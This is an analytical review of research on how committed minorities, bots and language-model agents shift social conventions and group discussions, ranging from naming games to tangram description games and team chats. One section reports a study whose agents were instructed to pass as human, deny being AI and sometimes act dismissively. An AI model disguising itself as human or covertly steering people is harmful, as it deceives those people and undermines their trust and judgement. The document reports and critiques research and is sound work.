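*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) calls these members "computer bots", but the original paper and its supplement call them confederates and do not say they were programs. The difference matters little for the result, because a program could have repeated one name just as well and the participants could not have told it from a person.

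In five groups, confederates made up at most 21 percent of the members. On average, only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name in the final round, and people who tried it tended to return to the old one. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and a majority of the other members adopted the new name. Between 72 and 100 percent adopted it where confederates made up 25 to 27 percent of the group, and all of them did where confederates made up 31 percent. In one pair of groups, the new name took hold only in the group with one more confederate.

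If the size of the minority made no difference, all five successes would fall in the same set of five groups about one time in 126. Ten groups are therefore enough to show that size mattered, but not to locate the critical mass precisely, because no group had a minority between 21 and 25 percent.

### Why a threshold appears

Switching early costs money. When a quarter of the members use the new name, someone who keeps using the old one matches three partners in four and gains 5 cents per meeting on average, while someone who switches loses 5 cents. But people know only what their recent partners typed, not how many members use each name, so a run of unusual partners can mislead them.

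In the researchers' model, each person gives the name they have heard most often in their last M meetings. With M at about 12, this rule correctly predicted 80 percent of participants' choices.

Suppose at first only the confederates use the new name. If they make up 20 percent of the group, the chance that at least 7 of a person's next 12 partners use it is about 0.4 percent. If they make up 25 percent, the chance is about 1.4 percent. Both chances are small, but each person who switches makes the new name more common, which raises the chance for everyone else.

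Let c be the committed share and x the share of the other members who have switched. A random partner then uses the new name with probability

q = c + (1 − c)x.

If a coin toss settles ties, the chance that the new name wins among 12 partners is

g(q) = P(7 or more of 12) + ½ P(exactly 6 of 12).

After everyone has had 12 new meetings, x becomes g(q), and the calculation starts again. The share of the other members using the new name then develops as follows:

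| Sets of 12 meetings | Minority of 20% | Minority of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 13 | 1.6% | 24% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 73% |

With a minority of 20 percent, the process stalls because converts soon return to the old name as fast as others leave it. With 25 percent, growth slows as x nears 10 percent but doesn't stop, then accelerates. The threshold in this calculation is 24.2 percent. Centola and colleagues found the same value when they simulated 1,000 agents for 1,000 rounds.

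A threshold appears because people don't adopt the new name until they hear it more often than any other. If each person instead copied a single random partner, as in the voter model, even a small minority would spread the new name steadily.

The threshold is sharp only if the group has enough time. The human trials lasted about 45 rounds on average. In simulations of that length, minorities of 25 to 30 percent often but not always overturned the convention. People may have learned faster than the simulated agents because they saw the name their partner chose at every meeting, while an agent recorded its partner's choice only when it was the listener.

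### Memory and preference

The critical mass rises when agents remember more meetings, because a larger sample of meetings is less likely to misrepresent the group. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, the critical mass was a little over 10 percent when agents remembered 4 meetings and about 40 percent when they remembered 100. In sparse networks, the critical mass fell slightly but stayed above 20 percent.

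Preferences also matter in an extended version of the model, where people multiply how often they have heard a name by how much they value a match on it. If the old name is worth 1 and appeared in 60 percent of recent meetings, it scores 0.6. A new name worth 2 that appeared in 40 percent scores 0.8, so the person switches to the less common name.

In the simulations, fewer than 10 percent of members could establish a name that the others valued twice as much as the old one, and the calculation above also gives just under 10 percent. If people instead value the old name twice as much, the calculation gives about 43 percent. Even a slight preference for the old name, just enough to decide ties, raises the critical mass from 24 to about 29 percent. The researchers write that overturning a convention people are attached to would require "only marginally larger" minorities, but by this calculation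 that is true only if the attachment is weak.

The experimental conditions favoured change because the convention was minutes old, the names were equally good, and nobody had reason to care about either except for the money. The strong financial incentive to match held the old name in place at first, then drew the last holdouts to the new one. Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25 percent as universal and expect the critical mass to differ between social settings. Their evidence that a threshold exists is much stronger than their evidence for any particular number in a workplace or an online forum.

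### Bots among people

Three years later, *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* (Ye, Zino and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar experiment in which the committed members were certainly programs. The 148 participants played in 20 groups of 12, each with two, three or four bots (17, 25 or 33 percent of the group). Everyone repeatedly chose between two options and saw what share of the others had picked each one in the last round. The bots first helped establish one option and then switched permanently to the other.

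Sixteen of the 20 groups followed the bots completely. In 15 of those, the change was abrupt once it began, regardless of the number of bots, although three groups first kept to the old option for several rounds.

The payment rule probably explains much of this high success rate. A group earned its bonus only if everyone made the same choice within 24 rounds, and the bonus shrank with time. Since the bots never changed their choice, people could earn the bonus only by joining them. In the naming experiment, by contrast, people who kept the old name could keep earning money from each other. The 16 successes therefore show that people will follow fixed bots when holding out leaves everyone without a bonus. They are weaker evidence that people will abandon a convention that still works for most of its users.

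The experiment's main contribution is its account of individual differences. People were more likely to choose an option if many others had just chosen it, if they had chosen it themselves, or if it was gaining ground. Ye and colleagues built a model from these three influences. For someone who still uses the old option, the advantage of switching is

A = b(2s − 1) − k + rΔ,

where s is the share of the others using the new option and Δ is the change in that share since the previous round. The weights b, k and r stand for coordination, inertia and attraction to trends. The person switches with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−7.8A)).

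The researchers divided people into "explorers" (b = 0.48, k = 0.10, r = 0.42) and "non-explorers" (b = 0.42, k = 0.42, r = 0.16). If a quarter of the others have just moved to the new option together, an explorer has about a 14 percent chance of switching, and a non-explorer about a 1 percent chance.

In simulations with 1,000 agents, committed minorities above 25 percent always overturned the convention fairly quickly. Those below about 19 percent failed to do so within 50,000 rounds, whatever the mix of people. Between these two levels, the result depended on the share of explorers, and a small drop in that share could increase the time needed from 10 to 100 rounds to more than 50,000. Two groups of the same size may therefore respond quite differently to the same number of bots.

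According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues showed in controlled experiments in 2021 that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point.

### When every member is a language model

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a version of the naming game with language-model agents and no people in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Pairs of agents chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt listed its last few meetings. The researchers started each population in full agreement on one letter, then added agents that always chose the other.

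When populations had started without any convention, they settled on M more often than on Q, so M was the stronger letter. The number of committed agents needed to overturn each letter was as follows:

| Model | To overturn M, the stronger letter | To overturn Q, the weaker letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
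| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on both the model and the letter being replaced. At 67 percent, the committed agents are a majority. In the Llama-3.1 population, agreement on Q collapsed without any committed agents. The figures come from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama-3-70B, so a difference of one or two agents means little.

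Llama-3.1 agents with no history chose the two letters about equally often, but they came to prefer M after mixed experiences. One agent had played Q and met M, then played M and met Q, while another had the same history with the letters exchanged. Both leaned towards M, choosing it 55 and 85 percent of the time. If the model treated the letters as equivalent, the two agents would have leaned in opposite directions. This bias affects how many committed agents it takes to change the group, but testing a single agent without a history would not reveal it.

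*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to every pair among eight names, using four small models and a mathematical model of large populations. In populations of a DeepSeek model, 3 percent of the agents could replace one name with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 percent. Another pair was nearly balanced, at 21 and 29 percent. Some changes happened spontaneously, and others were impossible with any number of committed agents. The critical mass also depended on population size, except in large populations, and adding a third name could raise or lower it.

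In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) compared model populations directly with the human result. He could estimate a critical mass for seven of twelve models that anyone can download and run. Two populations abandoned the convention when the minority reached 20 percent and five when it reached 30 or 40 percent, so none fell within the human range of 21 to 25 percent. In two more populations, even a 40 percent minority was not enough, and two others never formed a convention to overturn.

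The gap is less clear for the two models at 20 percent. Each population had 24 agents, so one agent is about 4 percentage points, which is more than the difference between 20 and 21 percent. The estimates are also only the smallest shares tested at which the minority won at least half the runs. The human range runs from the largest minority that failed to the smallest that succeeded in ten groups. There is better evidence that several models kept their convention against minorities that would probably have won over people in the same kind of game.

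Part of the explanation may be that copies of one model share preferences. In five of Bin Tareaf's populations, all of the first 20 pairs matched, always on the first name in the list. When he gave each agent the list in a different order, the agents took longer but still settled on a common name. A committed minority in such a population may be working against a preference that every other member shares. People naming a face would be less likely to have a shared preference.

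None of these populations contained a human, so the results cannot show how many language-model agents it would take to overturn a convention that people hold. How people and agents form a new convention together is a separate question. Most of the models were small or are now old, and their thresholds varied so much that one model's threshold is a poor guide to another's.

### Agents that yield easily

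A committed agent influences a group by never changing its choice. An agent can also influence a group by changing sooner than a person would, like the people with low thresholds in Granovetter's model of a riot, who join when few others have.

Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, tested whether language models have lower thresholds than people. They used two earlier surveys in which people chose between energy policies or messaging apps after seeing each option's features and the share of their peers who already supported or used it. The researchers gave the same kinds of choices to five language models and asked them to answer as individual survey participants, based on each person's age, education, income and other details. The comparison covered 277 people for the policies and 284 for the apps.

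From the choices, they estimated how much each respondent valued the features and the support of peers. The adoption threshold is then

τ = (U₀ − U_A) / γ,

where U₀ is the value of adopting nothing, U_A is the value of the option's features, and γ is the weight of peer support. Suppose that adopting nothing is worth 2 to someone and the features of an app are worth 1.4. If γ is 1.5, the person adopts once 40 percent of their friends have. If γ is 3, 20 percent is enough.

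All five models had lower average thresholds than people in both surveys. People's thresholds clustered near the two extremes, with many people willing to adopt almost at once and many others hardly ever, while the models' thresholds were mostly low. In the policy survey, peer support accounted for 13 percent of the weight in people's choices, compared with 51 percent for GPT-3.5, 32 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 24 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 mini was the exception at 12 percent. The result held when the researchers reworded the prompts, reordered the options or removed the models' memory of earlier answers.

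These results come from models answering a survey while playing a role, and the spread through a network is simulated. Feng and colleagues took 18 friendship networks recorded in American schools in 1994 and 1995, and assigned each node a threshold drawn from either the human or the model results. They started each policy or app at 1 percent of the nodes and let it spread. When GPT-3.5 agents made up 20 percent of the nodes, average support for the policies was 1.14 times as high as in all-human networks, and the number switching to a new app was 2.22 times as high. Adoption rose further as the share of agents increased, for all five models. The researchers call this the "amplifier effect".

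The totals include the agents' own adoptions, so they do not measure how much the simulated people changed. Even if people adopted exactly as before, adoption by every agent would raise total support by a factor of at least 1.14, provided that at most 59 percent of an all-human network had supported the policy. For the apps, the agents' own adoptions could account for the whole factor of 2.22 if at most 14 percent had switched without them. The agents probably had some influence on the simulated people, who respond to the share of their neighbours who have adopted.

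The simulation also assumes that people give an artificial neighbour's choice the same weight as a friend's. They might discount it if they knew it was artificial, or follow it more readily where they trust software. The simulation also doesn't let anyone drop a friend or reverse an adoption. The measured thresholds are therefore fair evidence that the tested models yield more readily than people in this kind of choice, but the amplifier effect in real mixed groups is still a prediction.

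Models yield easily in the survey, though several model populations in the naming game held on to their names more firmly than people. A difference between the tasks may explain this. Nothing penalises an agent in the survey for a mismatch when it considers a new option that others already support, while an agent in the naming game loses points whenever it leaves a convention that most partners still follow. The studies also mostly used different models, so neither result shows that language models are generally more stubborn or more compliant than people.

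Easily swayed agents could make it easier for a committed minority to impose its choice on a group. They don't favor a direction themselves, so they would speed up useful and harmful changes alike. In Ye and colleagues' simulations, a minority of 19 to 25 percent succeeded only if enough of the others were "explorers" who were quick to try something new. Language-model agents with low thresholds for switching might fill that role in a group of cautious people, so a smaller committed minority could succeed.

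## Language-model agents in a description game with people

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied groups that included both people and language-model agents, unlike the naming-game populations, which contained only language models. In their main experiment, the agents had the same goal as the people, to match their partners, and had no instructions to favour a particular description or hold out against the others.

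### Forty rounds with one shape

Each group had 24 members. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an Alibaba model that can read images as well as text. Every group saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, in all 40 rounds. In each round, every member wrote one English sentence describing it. The software paired members at random. After both partners had submitted their sentences, each saw the other's and a score for how similar the two were.

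The 127 human participants came from universities in China. They earned up to 2 yuan in a round for a close match and could lose 1 yuan for a poor one. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not whether their group included any agents or how many.

To score similarity, a program turned each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the sentences have little in common. Chen and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the average over all pairs of members,

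C = (2 / N(N − 1)) Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where N is 24, eᵢ is the embedding of member i's sentence, and the sum covers all 276 pairs. They also adjusted each member's score for personal style, but this adjustment cancels out of the group average.

A high similarity score can be misleading, because sentences about the same thing resemble each other even when they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared language models' answers to the same prompt and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers whose ideas differed. They used different embedding programs from Chen and colleagues, so their figures don't apply directly to Chen and colleagues' results. Still, the differences between Chen and colleagues' groups probably mean more than any one group's score.

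### Agreement at five shares of agents

Agreement in the final round was highest with a few agents, much lower when agents made up a third or half of the group, and high again when they made up three-quarters:

| Share of agents | People and agents | Final agreement | Compared with no agents | Pairs of two people | Pairs of two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0.695 | | 276 | 0 |
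| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | about 0.75 | 8.0% higher | 210 | 3 |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | about 0.53 | 23.1% lower | 120 | 28 |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | about 0.59 | 14.5% lower | 66 | 66 |
| 75% | 6 and 18 | 0.725 | 4.3% higher | 15 | 153 |

To see who had adapted to whom, the researchers measured how much closer each member had moved to the other side's average description from the first round. With three agents, the agents moved towards the people, and the group settled on a human description. With eight or 12 agents, the two sides favoured different descriptions and neither prevailed. With 18 agents, the people moved towards the agents.

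Chen and colleagues tested each share of agents in only one group. The number of people in each condition matches the number of human places in a single group of 24, so the whole pattern comes from five groups. If the share of agents made no difference, the two middle groups would still have the two lowest levels of agreement about one time in ten.

Groups of people can develop very different vocabularies under identical conditions. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) ran a similar shape-naming game with 15 separate groups of 24 people. On average, two groups shared only 35 percent of their combined vocabulary.

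An evenly mixed group gave the opposite result in a different task. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026), participants on a five-by-five grid chose and rewrote statements about whether red meat causes disease, trying to reflect what their neighbours would agree with. The researchers coded each statement as −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarisation as the variance. Polarisation ended at 0.45 in the all-human network and 0.20 in the network that was half people and half agents.

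Gaubert and colleagues also ran each of those two networks only once. They repeated an all-agent version 21 times, and the confidence interval they report implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs, which is larger than the gap between 0.45 and 0.20. Neither study can therefore establish whether an evenly mixed group tends to agree less than a human one.

Part of the dip in Chen and colleagues' results could also come from the mix of pairs in each group. For example, two people might score 0.70 with each other, two agents 0.80, and a person and an agent 0.50. Even if nobody influenced anybody, average agreement would then be 0.70 with no agents, 0.66 with three, 0.62 with eight or twelve, and 0.68 with 18. It falls in the middle because those groups contain the most pairs of a person and an agent. This cannot explain why three agents raised agreement, or why the group with eight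 agents agreed less than the one with twelve. But it makes the 0.725 in the group with 18 agents hard to interpret, since only 15 of that group's 276 pairs consisted of two people.

### A rabbit or a set of triangles

Groups with similar agreement scores settled on quite different descriptions. Groups led by people compared the figure to something, such as a rabbit, while groups led by agents listed triangles and squares. The agent-led descriptions were also less concrete, contained fewer ideas per ten words and more often divided the figure into parts. A larger Qwen model rated the sentences for analogy and for whether they treated the figure as a whole, and ratings by models from two other companies differed in the same direction.

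Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found the same contrast with a different model, GPT-5, and in many separate pairs. One partner described a tangram and the other had to pick it out of a grid. Analogies made up 68 percent of the descriptions in human pairs but only 5 percent in pairs of agents. Chen and colleagues had only a few groups, but this result makes it more likely that the contrast they found reflects a real difference between people and models.

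By the last of five blocks, human pairs in that study chose the right figure 93 percent of the time and agent pairs 99 percent, but mixed pairs only about 70 percent. Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use short analogies. Mixed pairs improved slightly but still did much worse than human pairs, so style alone did not explain the difficulty.

An agent can influence a group's words, its ideas or both. To measure influence on words, Chen and colleagues took every word that appeared in each of the last five rounds, leaving out common words such as "the". They found the round in which it first appeared and counted how often agents and people used it in that round and the next two. The agents' score for the word is

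s = (u_A / p_A) / (u_A / p_A + u_H / p_H),

where u_A and u_H are the numbers of uses by agents and people, and p_A and p_H are their shares of the group. Suppose that in a group of 8 agents and 16 people, agents use "triangle" 12 times in those rounds and people use it 6 times. The adjusted counts are 36 and 9, so the score is 0.8. A score of 0.5 would mean that both sides had contributed in proportion to their numbers. Averaging the scores, with more weight on words that the group used often at the end, gives the agents' lexical influence.

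Conceptual influence uses the same calculation for clusters of descriptions with similar objects, attributes and relations. The ratio of the two is

(conceptual influence + 0.01) / (lexical influence + 0.01),

with the small constant there to avoid dividing by zero. If agents introduce the idea of listing the figure's parts, and people take it up in their own words, conceptual influence might be 0.6 and lexical influence 0.4, for a ratio of about 1.5. A count of borrowed words would miss much of the agents' influence in such a group.

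When agents made up a third of the group, they supplied 60.7 percent of the words in its final vocabulary, but this group also agreed least. The final vocabulary includes words that only agents were still using, so eight agents repeating "triangle" could keep it on the list even if no person ever wrote it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the vocabulary people had taken from agents.

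### Copies that start close together and change little

Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence partly to the similarity of their first descriptions, since all the agents in a group were copies of one model. To choose the figure, the researchers had the same model describe each candidate ten times and kept only figures whose descriptions had an average similarity between 0.65 and 0.70. The all-human group reached 0.695 after 40 rounds, so the agents' descriptions were probably about as similar at the start as the people's were at the end.

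In Guilbeault and colleagues' game, the labels that spread in large groups were mostly those that many people had thought of independently. Several copies of a model can give one description the same advantage, even though it comes from a single source. Using different models might reduce this advantage but not remove it. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) found that answers to the same open-ended prompts had an average similarity of 0.857 within one model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between people.

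Copies of the same model can misunderstand each other at first, even though they share a starting point. In Jones and colleagues' game, pairs of GPT-5 agents chose the right figure 56 percent of the time in the first block, compared with 81 percent for human pairs. The agent pairs reached 86 percent in the second block.

The other part of the explanation is that agents changed their descriptions less than people did. Chen and colleagues measured persistence as the similarity between a member's sentence and the same member's previous one. They measured adoption as

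cos(new sentence, partner's sentence) − cos(previous sentence, partner's sentence),

which is positive if the member has moved towards the partner. As written, though, the formula uses the partner's sentence from the current round, which the member had not seen while writing. It therefore captures movement towards the group in general better than copying of a particular partner.

To test whether these tendencies mattered, the researchers changed the agents' instructions in two further groups, each with 8 agents and 16 people. In one group, they told the agents to keep their wording as stable as possible and avoid adopting a partner's expressions, and agreement fell. In the other, they told the agents to imitate their partners, and the agents had less influence on what the group converged on. Agents with the ordinary instructions partly kept their own wording and partly imitated their partners,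 a little like the robotic guppy that adjusted to a wary fish before holding its own course.

The stubborn agents made a group agree less, perhaps because they were committed to several different descriptions. Chen and colleagues had told each agent to stick to its own earlier wording. A committed minority can win over a whole group when its members all use the same word. In six additional trials, Guilbeault and colleagues had 37 percent of each group use the same rare labels, such as "sumo" for a shape that most groups called "crab", and all six groups adopted them.

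In a third group, the agents ran on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which could not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round. The people converged more easily among themselves. Each of these tests used a single group, and each change to the agents may have affected more than one trait. The smaller model, for example, may also have written worse descriptions, which people could have ignored for their quality rather than their inconsistency.

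Experiments without people give better evidence that consistency matters. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 agents played a naming game with meaningless labels. Each group had eight copies of each of three models from one family, and each model started with its own label. Over 108 trials per family, the strongest model's label won most often in all seven families, including Qwen 2.5.

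The researchers describe the change in a label's share, x_k, with the equation

dx_k/dτ = x_k (w_k x_k − Σ w_l x_l²),

where w_k is the "assertion strength" of the model that brought the label, the sum covers all the labels, and τ is time. A model with a high w repeats the most common label in its memory more often than that label's share would suggest. The fitted values for Google's Gemma 4 models are 3.44 for the largest and 2.52 for the smallest. If only their two labels were in play, the larger model's label would grow once it made up more than 2.52 / (3.44 + 2.52), or about 42 percent, of what agents were using. A more consistent model can therefore win from slightly below half.

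In a group of people and agents, w would have to describe the people too, and nobody has estimated it for people. Minegishi and colleagues' agents also exchanged single labels instead of sentences. Still, no label in the game was better than any other, so their result shows that one model can lead others without making better suggestions.

### Copying a partner who might be an AI

After the game, Chen and colleagues showed each person nine rounds that person had played, from early, middle and late in the session. For each round, people guessed whether their partner had been a human or an AI and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. In groups where agents made up half or less of the members, people were less willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI. In the group with 75 percent agents, they rated their willingness 0.88 points higher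 for partners they took for AI than for those they took for human.

Chen and colleagues conclude that people resist AI partners at first and gradually give way. But they compared different people in different groups, so the study does not show that anyone's reluctance faded over time. The reversal also comes from just six people. Their pay depended on matching whoever they met, and 18 of the 23 others in their group were agents, so they had good reason to give way.

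Across all the mixed groups, suspecting an AI lowered people's willingness to adopt a description by an estimated 0.46 points. People were more willing to adopt a description that was close to their own or to the group's average. The regression treats the 495 ratings as independent, although they came from 55 people in four groups. By a rough and pessimistic calculation, the effect of suspicion would become non-significant if ratings by the same person had a correlation of about 0.5, while the other two effects would become non-significant at about 0.1. The evidence that suspicion made people reluctant is therefore stronger than the evidence that pressure to conform overcame their reluctance.

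Disliking a description may also have led people to suspect an AI, rather than the reverse. In Jones and colleagues' study, 83 percent of people with an ordinary GPT-5 partner correctly identified it, so style can reveal that an agent is an AI.

People in the group with 75 percent agents were less satisfied with the final description than those in the group with 12.5 percent, even though the two groups had similar agreement scores. A tangram has no correct description, so people who gave way lost only a description they liked better. In a task with a right answer, people who gave way could also lose accuracy, but they would have a reason to hold out that players lacked in this game.

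## AI teammates in small discussion groups

People in the tangram game swapped single sentences with a changing series of partners. In a discussion, the same few people answer each other for minutes at a time, so an agent can also affect whether they listen, encourage one another or hold back. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) point out that workers who use AI also belong to teams of human colleagues, so they are often in discussions like this.

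### A robot that admitted weakness

Researchers studied artificial teammates before language-model agents were common. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) put a small humanoid robot into 51 groups of three people. Each group played 30 rounds of a game in which every player, including the robot, built a railway route on a tablet. If one player failed, the whole group failed the round.

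In some groups, the robot ended each round with a "vulnerable" comment, such as an admission of a mistake, a personal story or a joke. In others it made a neutral comment about the task, and in the rest it said nothing.

People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds over the whole game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of the extra talk was between people. The neutral robot also commented after every round, so the increase must have come from the content of the vulnerable robot's comments.

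How evenly people shared the conversation depended on something else. Traeger and colleagues scored each person's share of the talking as

E = (3/2) × |tᵢ/T − 1/3|,

where tᵢ is the time that person spoke and T is the total for the three people. The score is 0 for someone who does exactly a third of the talking and 1 for someone who does all of it. The average was 0.14 with either talking robot and 0.25 with the silent one. A person who does half the talking scores 0.25, while one who does 43 percent scores 0.14. A robot that spoke at all was therefore enough to make the conversation more even, whatever it said.

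People with the vulnerable robot also described their groups as more fun and positive than people with the neutral robot did, but not more supportive. The researchers think the comments made people more comfortable with each other. The results concern conversation and do not show that the groups played better.

Support from a robot can also replace some of the support people give each other. In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* (2020), each team had two people from the same group, one outsider and a robot. When the robot gave the outsider verbal support, the outsider spoke more, but the other two people gave the outsider fewer of the short responses that show someone is listening.

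### Supportive and contrarian teammates

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents that posed as people. Each of the 905 participants joined a three-member text chat in which none, one or two members were agents. Nobody told them until the study was over that a teammate might be artificial.

Each group had one of three tasks. In the analytical task, participants ranked 12 items salvaged from a plane crash by how useful they would be for surviving in the snow. In the ethical task, they decided whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. In the creative task, they invented a film plot. Participants did the task alone, discussed it for ten minutes, then did it alone again.

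An agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50 percent chance of posting each time, or about 12 messages per discussion. The researchers told supportive agents to praise ideas, ask for opinions and build agreement. They told contrarian agents to "challenge or dismiss suggestions" and to be blunt and occasionally annoyed. Because these instructions combined disagreement with mild rudeness, the experiment cannot show what polite disagreement would have done.

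After the discussion, participants rated their psychological safety, meaning how safe they felt taking risks such as raising a problem or admitting a mistake. Two raters who did not know which groups contained agents scored the quality of the discussion. The table shows how groups of two people and one agent differed from all-human groups, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Agent's style | Creative task | Ethical task | Analytical task |
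|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | Contrarian | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| Psychological safety | Supportive | +0.15 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| Discussion quality | Contrarian | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Discussion quality | Supportive | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
| Individual improvement | Contrarian | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.85 |
| Individual improvement | Supportive | +0.34 | +0.13 | +0.39 |

Yan and colleagues found that contrarian agents reduced safety and discussion quality in the creative task, with coefficients of −0.67 and −0.86. They write that the agents reliably did so across all three tasks, but these coefficients apply only to the creative task, which is the baseline in their regression. In the other two tasks, a single contrarian agent had little effect on discussion quality and a small or uncertain effect on safety. Two contrarian agents lowered safety by 0.58 to 0.88 in every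 task, but those groups had only one person each, so that result cannot show how people treated each other.

Discussion quality improved by a similar amount in all three tasks when the agent was supportive, but this may not reflect any change in the people. The raters scored the whole transcript, including the agent's messages. Their scoring guide assigned low marks for dismissing ideas and higher marks for asking clarifying questions, and the researchers had told the two kinds of agent to behave in roughly these ways. An agent could have changed the score without changing anything its teammates wrote. The safety ratings came only from people, so they are better evidence that the agents influenced their teammates.

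### Why the contrarian groups improved more

In the analytical task, people who had discussed the ranking with one contrarian agent moved closer to the experts' ranking than people from all-human groups did. The difference of 0.85 standard deviations remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan and colleagues suggest that disagreement improved people's thinking, as it sometimes does when human groups solve problems with a demonstrably correct answer.

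The agents' language model may also have learned the answer from its training text, since the task is a well-known training exercise and Johnson and Johnson published the expert ranking in 1987. People in all five arrangements with agents improved more than people in all-human groups, by 0.39 to 0.85 standard deviations. The gap between groups with one contrarian agent and groups with one supportive agent was not significant after correction (P = 0.126). There is good evidence that having an agent in the group helped with this task, but only weak evidence that the contrarian style was the reason.

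Two companion papers looked more closely at the conversations. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, analysed 92 groups doing the analytical task. Contrarian agents provoked more critical argument, and supportive ones encouraged people to combine their ideas. Individual learning depended on how well people reasoned, not on how much they said. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration*, analysed 97 groups doing the film task. The contrarian agents lowered satisfaction and safety without improving the plots, and the agents themselves produced most of the challenges.

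Judging by the tasks, agent styles and numbers of groups, both papers appear to draw on the same experiment, so they are better read as further analyses than as replications. However, Jin and colleagues describe their participants as university students, whereas only 7 percent of the larger sample gave "student" as their employment status.

Yan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a contrarian agent improves people's answers but worsens the atmosphere. Their evidence for the two effects comes from different tasks. In the film task, safety clearly fell, but performance did not improve. Performance did improve in the survival task, where the drop in safety was smaller and could have been due to chance.

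### Spotting the agent

At the end of the study, participants judged whether each teammate was a human or an AI. They labelled 30.8 percent of the agents and 27.6 percent of the people as AI. If the judgements were independent and participants could not tell the difference, a gap this wide would appear by chance about one time in seven.

People can be much better at recognising an AI agent when it isn't disguised, and most of them recognised GPT-5 in Jones and colleagues' tangram game. Yan and colleagues told their agents to write short, casual messages, make spelling mistakes, mention everyday experiences and deny being an AI. Their result therefore shows how well a disguised agent can pass as human in a ten-minute chat, and does not mean that people generally fail to recognise AI writing.

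The agents' effects on safety and discussion quality remained when the researchers adjusted for how well each person had told agents from people. They conclude that disclosure alone would not remove an agent's influence, but they did not test disclosure. Someone who knew from the start that a teammate was an AI could discount what it said during the discussion, unlike someone who only suspected it afterwards.

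### The most talkative member of the team

Yan and colleagues limited how often their agents could post. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied an agent that came to dominate the conversation. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. Students had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded in a storm. Halfway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

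Seventeen groups had three students each. The other 16 had two students and an agent called "Clever Lamarr", which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had instructions to behave as a peer. The researchers used software to compare each message with earlier ones and measure how much people took up each other's points.

The agent talked more than either student in all 16 groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. Students in these groups responded less to what others said than students in all-student groups did (average responsiveness score 0.065 versus 0.098), and others took up their points less (0.068 versus 0.099). Students also felt that influence was less equally shared and had a lower sense of belonging, although the difference in belonging was borderline.

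The students still contributed their own ideas, and measures of how much new information they offered did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group. Nixon and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent may be a "relational displacer", filling a place in the conversation where one person would otherwise have turned to another. The robot that supported an outsider may have had a similar effect.

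The main difficulty is that the groups with an agent also had one fewer student, so each student had only one other person to respond to instead of two. SmarterArticles notes that each student also participated less in the mixed groups, although one might expect students to talk more when there are two of them than when there are three. But if the researchers measured participation as a share of the conversation, an agent that contributed more than a third would leave each student less than a third on average. Groups of two students without an agent would help separate the effect of the agent from the effect of having one fewer student.

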